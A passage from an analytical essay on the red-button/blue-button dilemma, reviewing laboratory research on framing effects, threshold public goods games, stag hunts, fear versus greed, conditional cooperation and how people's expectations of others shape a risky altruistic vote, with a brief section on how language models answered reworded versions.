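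Later studies give a more mixed picture. Bernold et al. (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, tested both the Community and Wall Street names and positive and negative descriptions. In a repeated public goods game, people contributed more under the Community name or the positive description. But the wording did not affect unconditional contributions, which participants chose without knowing what others would give. It also did not change how much participants said they would give at each possible level of contributions from others, which again suggests that wording acts through expectations. Still, both expectations and concern for others helped to predict contributions in the repeated game, and their relative importance depended on the wording. The lack of an effect on unconditional contributions is also a reason for caution about expecting wording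 to matter for the buttons, which people press only once and without feedback.

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods*, found that a different kind of rewording did change people's planned responses. In one version, participants could create a shared fund by contributing to it. In the other, which had the same incentives, they could preserve an existing fund by not withdrawing from it. Across four experiments with about 2,100 people, the second version had fewer conditional cooperators and more free riders. Participants also judged the same cooperative behaviour as less kind in that version. Some misunderstood the incentives, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for this.

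These results are easier to reconcile if the name of a game and the description of its actions affect players differently. Calling a game "Community" changes what behaviour players expect, but not what pressing a button means. Describing a choice as withdrawing money instead of withholding a contribution changes what the player seems to be doing. The danger wording is more like a change in the description of an action, because it presents a vote to save everyone as a gamble with one's own life. It could reduce both people's desire to press blue and their confidence that others will.

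### How wording can change a reasonable vote

Suppose a voter values a stranger's life half as much as their own. By the calculation given earlier, this voter should press blue if they expect about 60% of people to do so, give or take ten points, but red if they expect 40%, with the same uncertainty. A wording that lowered the voter's estimate from 60% to 40% would therefore change their answer without making them less altruistic.

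People in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether this makes it reasonable to answer equivalent questions differently. One argued that anyone who sees that two versions have the same payoffs should make the same decision in both, and that a name like PEACE should not sway anyone. Another replied that the payoffs depend on what others choose, and others' choices depend on the wording. That person knew the two choices had the same structure, but would still press PEACE and agreed that nobody should walk into the blender.

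A third participant described the dilemma as a search for a Schelling point, an option that people choose because it stands out as the one others will probably choose. For an altruist, a unanimous red vote and a blue majority are equally good, and the difficulty is getting everyone to aim for the same one. The wording can help one of them stand out, provided everyone gets the same version.

Soave and Pirate Wires offered their rewordings as arguments to readers who already knew Urban's question. A reader who had missed the danger might notice it in the new version and switch to red. But if everyone else is still voting on Urban's wording, one reader's rephrasing is no reason to expect fewer blue votes. To change their vote, someone who pressed blue because they expected a large blue majority would need evidence that many other voters were also thinking of the question in its reworded form.

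A question's wording may also hint at what the person asking it thinks. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) found that people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had been full before, so a listener can learn something from a speaker's choice between two accurate descriptions. Someone who reads that people who press blue will die unless enough others join them may reasonably take this as a warning from the pollster, and expect other readers to do the same.

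### Answers from language models

AI language models have answered two versions of the dilemma very differently. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave both versions to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times each, labelling the safe option A and the risky one B. When the prompt described what would happen to "you", much like the danger wording, the models chose the risky option in 4.3% of trials. When it described what would happen to each group and mentioned that everyone could survive, they chose it in 68.8%. Mistral's models never chose the risky option under the first prompt and always chose it under the second, while the share for DeepSeek's models rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. Under the second prompt, models chose the risky option in 25% of trials with reasoning switched on and 81% with it off, though some of that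 gap may be because the two sets of trials used different mixes of models.

The prompts were not perfectly matched, since only the first specified that every living human had to choose. The researchers also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so 20 trials of one model provide much less information than trials of 20 different models. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 64 points. But models have no lives to lose, so the result cannot show how much the same change of wording would affect people's answers. Models also give different answers to the same wording. In an informal test by Pirate Wires, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 chose blue, while Grok and Gemini chose red.

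## Threshold games played for money in the laboratory

In one set of one-shot threshold games from 1986, between half and nearly nine tenths of players took the risk, depending on the payoffs. In every version, though, taking the risk could earn them money. A later experiment in Germany and Spain included choices with exactly the same payoffs as the button dilemma, in euros instead of lives, and only about one person in seven took the risk.

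### Fear and greed

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) removed one motive at a time from a threshold public goods game to find out whether fear or greed does more to discourage contributions. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) describes the procedure and results.

The players, students and townspeople who had answered newspaper advertisements, sat in groups of seven strangers. Each received a promissory note for $5 and chose once, in secret, whether to keep it or give it to the group. If enough people gave (three in some groups, five in others), all seven received a $10 bonus. The experimenters quizzed everyone on the payoffs beforehand. Afterward they paid people one at a time so that nobody could find out who had given.

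In the standard version, both reasons for keeping the money applied. A second version refunded the givers if too few people gave, which removed the fear. A third capped everyone's earnings at $10 if the group succeeded, in effect taking the money from those who had kept it, which removed the greed. Dawes and colleagues did not test payoffs that match the button dilemma, but the last row of the table shows what they would be.

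| Version | Giver, if too few give | Giver, if enough give | Keeper, if too few give | Keeper, if enough give | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0 | $10 | $5 | $15 | 51% |
| Refund | $5 | $10 | $5 | $15 | 58% |
| Capped earnings | $0 | $10 | $5 | $10 | 87% |
| Button dilemma in dollars | $0 | $10 | $10 | $10 | Not tested |

The standard version had 25 groups, the refund version 19 and the capped version 25. At these sample sizes, chance could easily explain the refund's seven-point effect but not the cap's 36-point effect. Dawes and colleagues concluded that greed stops more people from giving than fear does.

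The capped version comes closest to the button dilemma, because fear was the only reason left for keeping the money. The important difference is that a red presser is equally well off whether blue succeeds or fails, whereas a player who kept the $5 ended up with $10 if the group succeeded and only $5 if it failed. A player whose gift brought the group to the threshold therefore earned $5 more than by keeping the money.

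This makes giving sensible for a selfish player who trusts the others, whereas a selfish voter never has such a reason to press blue. Giving pays if it is more likely to bring the group up to the threshold than to leave it short. If the other six players decide independently and are equally likely to give, giving pays when that likelihood is above about 34% in groups that need three givers, or 66% in groups that need five. Since 87% of people gave, a selfish player who had guessed this would have given too.

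The standard version is in some ways better evidence that people are willing to take a losing bet. Giving pays there only if a player's chance of completing the threshold is above one half, and under the same assumptions that chance can never exceed 33%. Half of the players still gave. But they were also offering more than a blue presser does, because every member of a successful group earned a $10 bonus, while a blue majority saves only the people who pressed blue.

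Fear could matter more in the button dilemma than the refund's small effect suggests. A refund makes giving safe, so players may expect more of the others to give, which makes it more tempting to let them pay. Dawes and colleagues predicted this, and players' stated expectations gave it some support. With the buttons, nobody can profit from others' blue votes, so removing the danger would not create a new temptation. The capped version is a better measure of the effect of fear alone. At most 13% of its players kept their money out of fear, though they were risking $5 and had a chance of earning $5 more.

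Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, found a larger role for fear. They had 12 groups of five people play three versions of a similar game, in which the group needed three contributions. One version gave players both fear and greed as motives not to contribute, one only greed and one only fear. Both motives reduced contributions, greed more than fear. Unlike Dawes's players, these people played many rounds, so they could learn what it was like to waste a contribution. But repetition can't fully explain the larger role of fear, because in *Cooperation in PD Games*, an experiment with four one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, the payoffs linked to fear and to greed both helped predict people's choices.

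Secrecy probably made success harder in these games. In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) also used groups of five with a threshold of three. Groups did worse when everyone chose privately and at the same time than when they chose in turn. Talking helped even more. Caporael and colleagues describe 12 groups that could discuss the decision first. Every group agreed on who should give, usually by drawing lots, and all 12 earned the bonus. Voters in the button dilemma can't see one another's choices or agree on a plan.

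### A sure sum or a bet on other people

An experiment can measure people's confidence in others more precisely by offering them a series of safe alternatives and seeing when they stop taking the risk. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, did this with 174 people in Frankfurt and Barcelona, mostly students of business and economics. They also analysed the choices of 86 people, mostly members of the high-IQ society Mensa, who played for smaller sums at a meeting in Cologne.

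Participants were in groups of four, seven or ten and did not know who else was in their group. They were given lists of ten rows, and in each row they chose between option A, a sure sum, and option B, which paid €15 if enough people in the group chose B in the same row and nothing otherwise. The sure sum rose from €1.50 in the first row to €15 in the last. Nobody learned what the others had chosen until they had made all their choices, and the computer then picked one row at random for payment.

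Most people chose B while the sure sum was small and switched to A as it grew. The sum at which they switched shows how much the bet was worth to them. A risk-neutral person who switches at €9 thinks the chance of success is about 60%, because 60% of €15 is €9. But a cautious person who is just as confident in the others might switch at €6. To allow for this, the researchers included a list in which B was a lottery with a two-thirds chance of paying €15. Someone who switches at the same sum in both lists is treating the bet on others as a two-thirds chance, however much they dislike risk.

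These are the highest sure sums that people in Frankfurt turned down, on average, in order to choose B:

| What B needed to pay out | Groups of 4 | Groups of 7 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the others | €9.30 | €8.60 | €9.40 |
| Two thirds of the others | €6.60 | €6.20 | €6.50 |
| All of the others | €4.90 | €4.40 | €4.00 |
| Lottery with a two-thirds chance | €7.60 | €7.50 | €7.50 |

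Higher thresholds made people much less willing to take the risk. When B needed a third of the others, 55% of the Frankfurt participants required a higher sum than in the lottery and 15% accepted a lower one, so most thought success was more likely than two in three. When B needed two thirds of the others, 18% required a higher sum than in the lottery and 52% accepted a lower one.

Even so, people adjusted less to the threshold than they might have. Suppose someone in a group of seven thinks that any number of the other six, from none to all, is equally likely to choose B. That person should switch at about €10.70 when B needs two of the others, €6.40 when it needs four and €2.10 when it needs all six. Heinemann and colleagues found that a strategy close to this would have earned most participants more than the alternatives they considered. Participants actually switched at €8.60, €6.20 and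 €4.40 on average, which suggests that they were too pessimistic about low thresholds and too optimistic about high ones.

Small changes in people's willingness to choose B could greatly change a group's chances. In Frankfurt's groups of ten, when B needed seven people to succeed, 80% chose it over a sure €4.50, which gave a randomly formed group an 88% chance of success. When the sure amount was €6, just over half chose B, and the chance fell to 22%.

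In nearly all of these choices, B could pay more than A, so a selfish person might reasonably take the risk. The last row, however, was the button dilemma with money in place of lives. Choosing A paid €15 for certain, while choosing B paid the same €15 only if enough others chose it too.

The number of people who chose B in that row can be worked out from the chances of success that Heinemann and colleagues report. When B needed a third of the others to choose it too, or 40% to 50% of the whole group, 22 of the 146 people in Frankfurt chose it, along with 8 of 28 in Barcelona and between 5 and 7 of 86 in Cologne, about 14% of all participants. Some of them were probably careless, because 12 people chose the lottery in every row, even when they could have had €15 for certain.

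That is far below blue's share in any of the polls, but several things might explain the difference. The instructions described only what a person choosing B would be paid, much as the danger wording does, and did not mention rescuing anyone. The list also drew attention to the sure sum, which grew with each row until B no longer had any advantage. And choosing B could help only adults who had passed a test of the rules and then taken a pointless risk with €15. Many people who would let those adults lose the money might still want to save toddlers who had pressed the wrong button.

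### First choices and later ones

Experimenters have studied two-person stag hunts, usually played over many rounds, more often than larger one-shot threshold games. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross (1992) offered players a choice between a safe 800 points and a risky option that paid 1,000 points if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Players changed partners after each round. In the later rounds, both players chose the safe option in 97% of pairs. When both could send a message before choosing, both took the risk in 91% of pairs.

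A selfish player in that game should take the risk only if the other player is more than 80% likely to take it too. This makes the safe option risk dominant, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either option. People in stag hunts often start by trying for the better outcome and drift towards the risk-dominant option as they play more rounds. After being let down a few times, a player has good reason to expect it to happen again.

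But the drift isn't inevitable. *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People hunted stag more often when it was risk dominant, but behaviour still varied widely between games. Some groups did the opposite of what risk dominance predicts, whether that meant taking the risk or playing safe.

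People press the buttons only once, so first choices in these games are more relevant than later ones. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) used choices of this kind to measure personality. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, they had more than 600 people play seven stag hunts without learning the results. The same people then played a longer game in pairs. They could pay to increase the reward for working together, but received it only if both chose the team task.

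People who had taken more risks in the seven stag hunts were more likely to invest in the team and to choose the team task. 43% of pairs achieved the best possible result, and a pair whose average stag hunt score was one standard deviation higher was about seven percentage points more likely to do so. *Coordination and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2025) similarly found that people who hunted stag were more likely to cooperate in a game that could continue indefinitely.

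People who take a risk on others in one game therefore seem more willing to do so in another, but this may not be the same as willingness to make a sacrifice, because hunting stag can be profitable. Capraro, Rodriguez Lara and Ruiz Martos (2020) compared stag hunt choices with a task in which people chose between an equal division of money and one with a larger total. Those who hunted stag tended to choose the larger total. Moral choices in the task did not predict who would hunt stag, although earlier research had linked them to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

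### What larger groups change

A famous failure of coordination in the laboratory came from a stag hunt with many players and more than two options. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose a number from 1 to 7 in every round. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents for each point of their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. But a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

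In the first round, 31% of students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1, but no group's lowest number was above 4. People who had chosen high numbers lost money and then chose lower ones. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing 1. When the same researchers had people play in fixed pairs, almost all the pairs ended up choosing 7.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, explained the results as people adapting over time after starting out uncertain about one another. Later experiments support the idea that a group's history matters, since experimenters have kept large groups choosing high numbers by starting with small groups and adding a few newcomers at a time, as long as the newcomers knew how earlier rounds had gone.

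Large groups have trouble in this game because one cautious player can spoil the result for everyone. If each player has a 95% chance of choosing 7, both members of a pair will do so about 90% of the time, but all 15 members of a group will do so only 46% of the time. Heinemann and colleagues found the same problem in one-shot choices. When B paid only if everyone in the group chose it, and the alternative was a sure €1.50, about two thirds to four fifths of people in Frankfurt chose B. A randomly formed group of four had a 37% chance of succeeding, compared with 9% for a group of seven and 2% for a group of ten.

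With a majority threshold, however, a larger group makes whichever choice people lean towards more likely to win. If each person independently has a 60% chance of pressing blue, blue wins a majority about 68% of the time among five people and about 98% of the time among 101. If each has a 40% chance, blue is almost certain to lose in the larger group. Group size alone is therefore no reason to expect blue to lose. In Frankfurt, group size also had no clear effect on people's choices when the share of others that B needed stayed the same.

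The collapse in large groups is more relevant to the hope that everyone will press red, because that plan also works only if everyone takes part. But pressing red carries no risk, so fear would not undermine the plan as it did in the experiment.

### What larger losses change

A higher threshold can also increase the amount each person has to risk. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, studied groups of ten students who each received 10 tokens per round and could usually give as many as they liked. Depending on the session, the group needed 25, 50 or 75 tokens, so an equal share was 2.5, 5 or 7.5 tokens. Cadsby and Maynes also varied the reward, so groups with the same potential profit can be compared.

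In five of the sessions without refunds, each student would gain 15 tokens if the group reached its threshold with equal contributions. The group that needed 25 tokens succeeded in 16 of 25 rounds. Three groups that needed 50 succeeded in a combined 13 of 64 rounds, and the group that needed 75 never succeeded. It gave an average of 65.5 tokens a round in its first five rounds, but only 31 in its last five. Another group with the same threshold and reward, but with refunds for failed contributions, kept giving about 72 tokens a round and succeeded in 10 of 25 rounds.

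These are only a few groups, but the same pattern held across all 45 sessions, where high thresholds made success less likely unless players could get their money back. Fear therefore seems to matter more when people have more to lose, which may be why refunds made so little difference to Dawes's players. In one of the replications that Caporael and colleagues describe, all groups needed five of seven people to give. Nine of 35 people gave in the standard version and 15 of 35 in the refund version. This gap was larger than the average but could still be due to chance.

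Cadsby and Maynes also found that larger rewards increased contributions. That isn't an option in the button dilemma, where a blue majority brings no reward. Larger rewards don't always help in a stag hunt, either. Heinemann and colleagues cite an experiment by David Schmidt and others (2003) in which people's choices depended on how risky the stag was relative to the rabbit, but not on how much better the stag outcome was.

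Possible losses may also deter people more than equally large missed gains. In *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, people played three stag hunts that differed only by a constant amount added to or subtracted from every payoff. People tended to avoid an option that could lose them money when the alternative was a sure gain. This effect was hard to detect in the first round and grew with repetition, so it may be weak in a one-shot choice over small sums. Losing one's life is a far larger loss than any these games can reproduce.

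In another kind of threshold game, a larger loss makes people contribute more. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed a game to imitate the danger of climate change. Groups of six students each had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, they all kept whatever they had left. If it collected less, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

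Half of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. A student who gave an equal share of the target, €20, kept €20 for certain if the group succeeded. If nobody in the group gave anything, a student could expect to keep €4 on average at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%, so only the groups facing a 90% risk had a clear financial reason to cooperate.

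Unlike button voters, Milinski's students could see what the others had given after each round and adjust. They also had no safe option like the red button, because those who gave nothing faced the same risk as everyone else if the group failed. A worse disaster therefore gave selfish students more reason to contribute. In the button dilemma, a worse outcome for losing blue voters would only make a selfish voter more certain to press red. For an altruist, it would increase the voter's own possible loss and the losses a decisive vote could prevent in the same proportion, so the break-even weight from the earlier calculation would stay the same.

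## What people expect others to do

An altruist deciding whether to press blue has to guess how everyone else will vote. Open Forum lists a belief that humanity is "inherently good" as one reason for pressing blue, and anyone who holds that belief will also think blue is more likely to win. A voter who expects 55% of people to press blue, give or take ten points, should press it too if they value a stranger's life at least 0.18 times as much as their own. If the same voter expects 45%, that minimum more than doubles, to 0.39.

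A voter has to judge both how much other people care about strangers and how much they trust one another to care, because everyone is guessing what the rest will do. If everyone would gladly press blue if others joined them, but thinks the rest are too selfish to do so, red wins, and someone who knew this would have no reason to press blue.

### Conditional cooperation

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how much people's generosity depends on other people's. They had 44 students at the University of Zurich play a linear public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Each token given to the group earned every member, including the giver, 0.4 tokens.

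Each student first chose how much to give without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount the others might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll picked one member of each group, who gave the amount in the row of their table that matched the others' actual choices. A selfish student should have written zero in every row.

Thirteen of the 44 did so. Another 22, or half, were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Six gave more until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then cut back, and three fitted none of these patterns. Most of the conditional cooperators favoured themselves a little. Only four matched the others exactly, and 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average.

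Later experiments have found somewhat more conditional cooperators. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk (2018) combined 17 replications, which had about 7,000 participants in total, and classed roughly 60% as conditional cooperators and a fifth as free riders. But some of them may have misunderstood the game. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) had people fill in the same kind of table for a game against computers, which could not benefit from anyone's generosity. Many still gave more when the computers gave more.

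Among those who did understand, matching probably reflected a sense of fairness. In this game a token helps the others by the same amount whatever they give. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that people who only wanted to help, or who enjoyed giving, would therefore give the same amount in every row. With the buttons, even an altruist who doesn't care about fairness has to be a conditional cooperator, because a blue vote saves nobody unless other people bring blue to within one vote of winning. The share of people whose choice depends on others could therefore be larger than it was in Zurich.

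### Cooperators expect more cooperation

In 1977, Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee had groups of eight play a social dilemma once for money. Each player earned $2.50 if all eight cooperated, but a player could earn $8 more by defecting. About 31% cooperated in groups that could not discuss the game, and 72% in groups that could. The players also predicted one another's choices, and cooperators expected more cooperation than defectors did.

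*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) reported a strong link between expecting others to cooperate and cooperating oneself in all three studies that had asked about expectations. Greed could have reversed this link by tempting people who expected cooperation to defect. The button dilemma involves no greed, so people who expect others to cooperate have even less reason to choose the safe option.

In two of the studies, defectors predicted the overall rate of cooperation more accurately than cooperators did. But in the 1977 experiment they were no better than cooperators at predicting which players would cooperate, and everyone was bad at it. In groups where only 31% cooperated, anyone who expected little cooperation from the others was bound to come close to the actual rate.

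Four decades of further research have confirmed that people who expect others to cooperate are more likely to cooperate themselves. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) combined 34 samples totalling about 4,900 people and found a correlation of 0.63, which is very high for social psychology. It also compared people who usually prefer to share points equally with people who prefer to get more for themselves. The sharers expected more cooperation, but in both groups, expecting cooperation was strongly linked to cooperating.

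Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, found that trust matters most when self-interest and the common interest are furthest apart. Their index of this conflict divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and being exploited. A lower number means more conflict. The button dilemma scores zero, the lowest possible value, because everyone lives whether all press blue or all press red. Trust might therefore matter more in the button dilemma than in most experiments, though Balliet and Van Lange studied only games in which players do better under mutual cooperation than mutual defection.

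### Why beliefs and choices go together

The simplest explanation for the link is that people predict what others will do and then act on that prediction. But they might instead decide what to do themselves and then assume that others will do the same. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought on average that about 62% of others would agree, and those who refused thought that only about a third would. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect.

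Dawes later argued that such projection can be reasonable, because one's own choice is evidence about what people are like. Suppose a voter starts out thinking that every possible blue share is equally likely, so their average guess is 50%. Their own leaning gives them a sample of one, and under the rules of probability they should raise their guess to 67% if they lean towards blue or lower it to 33% if they lean towards red. Two sensible people can therefore disagree by 33 points when their own leanings are their only evidence.

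This reasoning can also reinforce a voter's original leaning. The break-even weight is 1 for someone who considers every blue share equally likely, but it falls to 0.5 for a voter who leans blue and rises to 1.5 for one who leans red. Anyone who has seen a good poll of thousands of people should barely count their own leaning as evidence of how others will vote.

People may also use their beliefs about others as excuses. Someone who has defected may feel better for thinking that everyone else would have done the same. If so, the link between expectations and choices should be stronger when researchers ask about expectations after the choice. Pletzer and colleagues cite an analysis of 104 studies in which the order made no difference. This is only weak evidence against excuses, because people asked for their expectations first may already have decided what to do.

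Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee also had some people watch the game without playing and predict the players' choices. The players' predictions varied more than the observers', which suggests that having to choose made the players' beliefs differ more. Either projection or excuse-making could have this effect.

People's beliefs may also come from experience that their own behaviour has shaped. Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski argued in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (1970) that competitive people provoke competition from those they deal with, and so conclude that most people are competitive. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) notes that people who mix with others like themselves may also overestimate how common their own views are. A blue presser whose friends all say they would press blue may be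 right about those friends, but they are an unrepresentative sample.

### What happens when researchers change beliefs

If people act on their beliefs, changing what they believe should change what they do. The contribution table is a good test of this. The same student gave different amounts depending on what the others had given, without needing to guess at their behaviour or make excuses. This shows that beliefs can influence choices, at least when people are certain of them.

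Outside the laboratory, the effects have been smaller. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2004) studied students at the University of Zurich who could add a donation to two charitable funds when they paid their fees. Some read that 64% of students had given in the past and others that 46% had. The share who gave was only about two percentage points higher among those who read the 64% figure.

In experiments, telling people how many others support climate action has had mixed effects. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk told some Americans how many of their compatriots were trying to fight global warming, a figure that most people underestimate. Those Americans then gave somewhat more to a climate charity than people who had not been told. But Kevin Tiede and colleagues found no such effect on donations in experiments in Germany and the United States. Milligan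 (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports that Tiede's team told some participants that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF. More of these participants said that they would give too, but actual donations did not clearly increase. Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026), in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, found that the effect of correcting people's beliefs depended on what they had believed before and on what they were then asked to do.

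News about what others are doing could have a larger effect on choices in the button dilemma than on donations to WWF. A donation does much the same good whether or not others donate, so learning that others are generous gives a donor little practical reason to join them. A credible report that 70% of the world was about to press blue would remove nearly all the danger of pressing it and nearly all the need to, but people who wanted to side with the rescuers could then do so safely.

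### How accurate expectations are

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) found that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. In one of their studies, 63% of students said they would give blood without pay and 73% said they would for $15. Students guessed that the payment would nearly double the share of donors, from about a third to about three fifths.

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) found an error in the opposite direction. Students greatly overestimated their own generosity but predicted other people's much more accurately. Before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil, and the students guessed that 56% of others would. Only 43% did. In a prisoner's dilemma played for money, 84% of one group said they would cooperate, and the group guessed that 64% of others would. Among the people who actually played, 61%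 cooperated.

The largest study of such beliefs is a survey by Andre and colleagues (2024) of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. The researchers asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%, and it was too low in every country. Falk told Anthropocene Magazine (*You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act*, 2024) that only 30% of the world's population thinks a majority in their country is willing to contribute. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't.

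These studies seem to contradict one another until one separates what people say from what they do:

| Behaviour | Said or did | Actual share | Average guess about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving blood for nothing (Miller and Ratner) | Said | 63% | About 33% |
| Giving blood for $15 (Miller and Ratner) | Said | 73% | About 62% |
| Giving 1% of income for the climate (Andre and colleagues) | Said | 69% | 43% |
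| Giving 1% of income to WWF (Tiede and colleagues) | Said | 37% | 34% |
| Giving 1% of income to WWF (Tiede and colleagues) | Did | 4% | 23% |
| Buying a daffodil (Epley and Dunning) | Did | 43% | 56% |
| Cooperating for money (Epley and Dunning) | Did | 61% | 64% |

People's guesses about others were too low in all four cases where the others said what they would do, and too high in all three where they had to act. Someone who expects 45% of the world to press blue might therefore underestimate how many people would choose blue in a poll and overestimate how many would press it with their lives at stake.

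Part of this pattern may come from how people guess percentages rather than from their opinions about human nature. When people are unsure of a percentage, they tend to guess nearer the middle of the scale, so they overestimate rare behaviour and underestimate common behaviour. In *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, Tiede and colleagues concluded that this tendency could account for both kinds of error in their experiments. But it cannot fully explain why people in the worldwide survey guessed 43% when the actual figure was 69%, because a pull towards 50% would not take guesses below 50%. Something else must also have lowered them, possibly an exaggerated idea of others' selfishness.

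In the button problem, the size of people's error in guessing how many others will press blue matters less than whether it puts their guess on the wrong side of the threshold. If 90% were ready to press blue and everyone guessed 65%, few would be frightened into pressing red, because they would still expect blue to win. If 55% were ready and everyone guessed 45%, the error would be smaller, but it could lead enough people to switch to red that those who still pressed blue would die.

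### When willing people expect too little

Suppose 60% of a population of eight billion would press blue if they expected a blue majority, but would otherwise press red. The other 40% would press red whatever they expected. The result then depends on how many of the willing people wrongly expect blue to get only 45%:

| Share of the willing who expect only 45% blue | Actual blue share | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
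| None | 60% | None |
| 10% | 54% | None |
| 20% | 48% | 3.84 billion |
| 50% | 30% | 2.4 billion |
| All | 0% | None |

Blue fails once a sixth of the people willing to press it (a tenth of the whole population) lose confidence. If everyone willing to press blue loses confidence, nobody dies, but only because this hypothetical population has no toddlers or other people who would press it regardless.

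Projection could help blue in such a population. Suppose 55% of people expect a blue majority. If the willing and the unwilling are equally optimistic, blue gets 55% of the willing, or 33% of the vote, and loses. But if people project their own leanings, perhaps 85% of the willing and 10% of the unwilling expect a majority. The overall figure is still 55%, but blue gets 51% of the vote and wins.

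Real people would not all switch at exactly 50%. A very altruistic voter who expected 45% to press blue but was unsure might still press it, which would make the population less fragile than the table suggests. On the other hand, the willing people in the example underestimate the blue share by only 15 points, compared with 26 points in the climate survey.

### No forecasts of the button vote

No published survey appears to have asked people to predict the result of the button vote. YouGov asked its respondents only which button they would press, so their answers can't show whether those who chose red doubted that blue would win or were unwilling to take even a small risk. A convincing poll might change the mind of someone who pressed red expecting 30% blue, but probably not of someone who expected 80%.

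Asking people how others would vote might also give a better estimate of the vote itself. Before the 2020 American presidential election, pollsters asked people how they and their social contacts would vote. According to the University of Leeds' *Election polls are more accurate*, Joe Biden led by 9.3 points in people's answers about themselves and by 3.4 points in their answers about their contacts. He won by about 4.5 points. People have less reason to flatter their friends than themselves, so a similar question about the buttons might produce a smaller blue majority. But the method may work less well there, because most people have heard their friends talk about politics and few have seen them risk their lives for strangers.

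## Altruism and other motives for taking the risk

Someone who presses blue may want to save strangers, protect their own child, avoid guilt or look good. Concern for others probably matters a good deal. In a 2024 paid version of the dilemma, about seven in ten people took a risk that could not earn them anything. But personality tests predict cooperation only modestly, and the evidence that people's first instinct is to cooperate has not held up well.

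### Reasons for pressing blue

No published survey appears to have asked people why they chose a button and sorted their answers. YouGov recorded only the choice. The reasons people give in essays and online arguments show the range of motives, but not how common each one is.

Blue's supporters most often mention strangers who might press blue by mistake, such as toddlers and people with mental impairments. In Open Forum, Conway imagined other replies, including a feeling of responsibility for any deaths and worry that family and friends might pick blue.

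The wish to save a relative may be stronger than the wish to save a stranger, but it justifies much less risk, because a decisive vote would save billions of strangers and only a few relatives. A voter who expects 60% blue, give or take ten points, has about a one in 3.3 billion chance of casting the decisive vote and a 16% chance of dying. To press blue only to save one child, this voter would have to value the child's life about 500 million times as much as their own. Parents who say they would do it may mean that they wouldn't want to outlive the child. In that case they lose little by pressing blue, since they would die only in an outcome they wouldn't want to survive.

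Other people say they would hate to live in a world of red pressers. Kreuder describes the fear that only calculating people would be left. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay for the AI company Softmax, adds that society might break down if 20% to 40% of the population vanished. Voters with either fear would place less value on surviving a blue defeat. If a voter thinks life afterwards would be half as good, the expected loss from pressing blue halves, and so does the break-even weight. A voter who thinks life afterwards would not be worth living has no reason to press red, however selfish they are. The Renegade Coder's *You've Fallen for the Red/Blue Button Trap* rejects this motive, arguing that circumstances decide which button people press far more than character does.

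Guilt can influence a voter even when the result isn't close, because people can feel responsible for deaths that their vote did not cause. Fear of being judged makes less sense under the rules of the dilemma. The vote is private, so if blue wins, nobody can tell who pressed red. If blue loses, every survivor pressed red, including anyone who might judge them. But in a poll or an online argument, people can look generous by choosing blue without risking their lives.

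### Reasons for pressing red

Many red pressers simply want to live, but some are thinking of other people. Pirate Wires describes a duty to stay alive for those closest to you, and suggests that conservatives focus more on family and friends while liberals focus on humanity as a whole. That might help explain the gap between the parties in YouGov's survey, though YouGov did not test this explanation.

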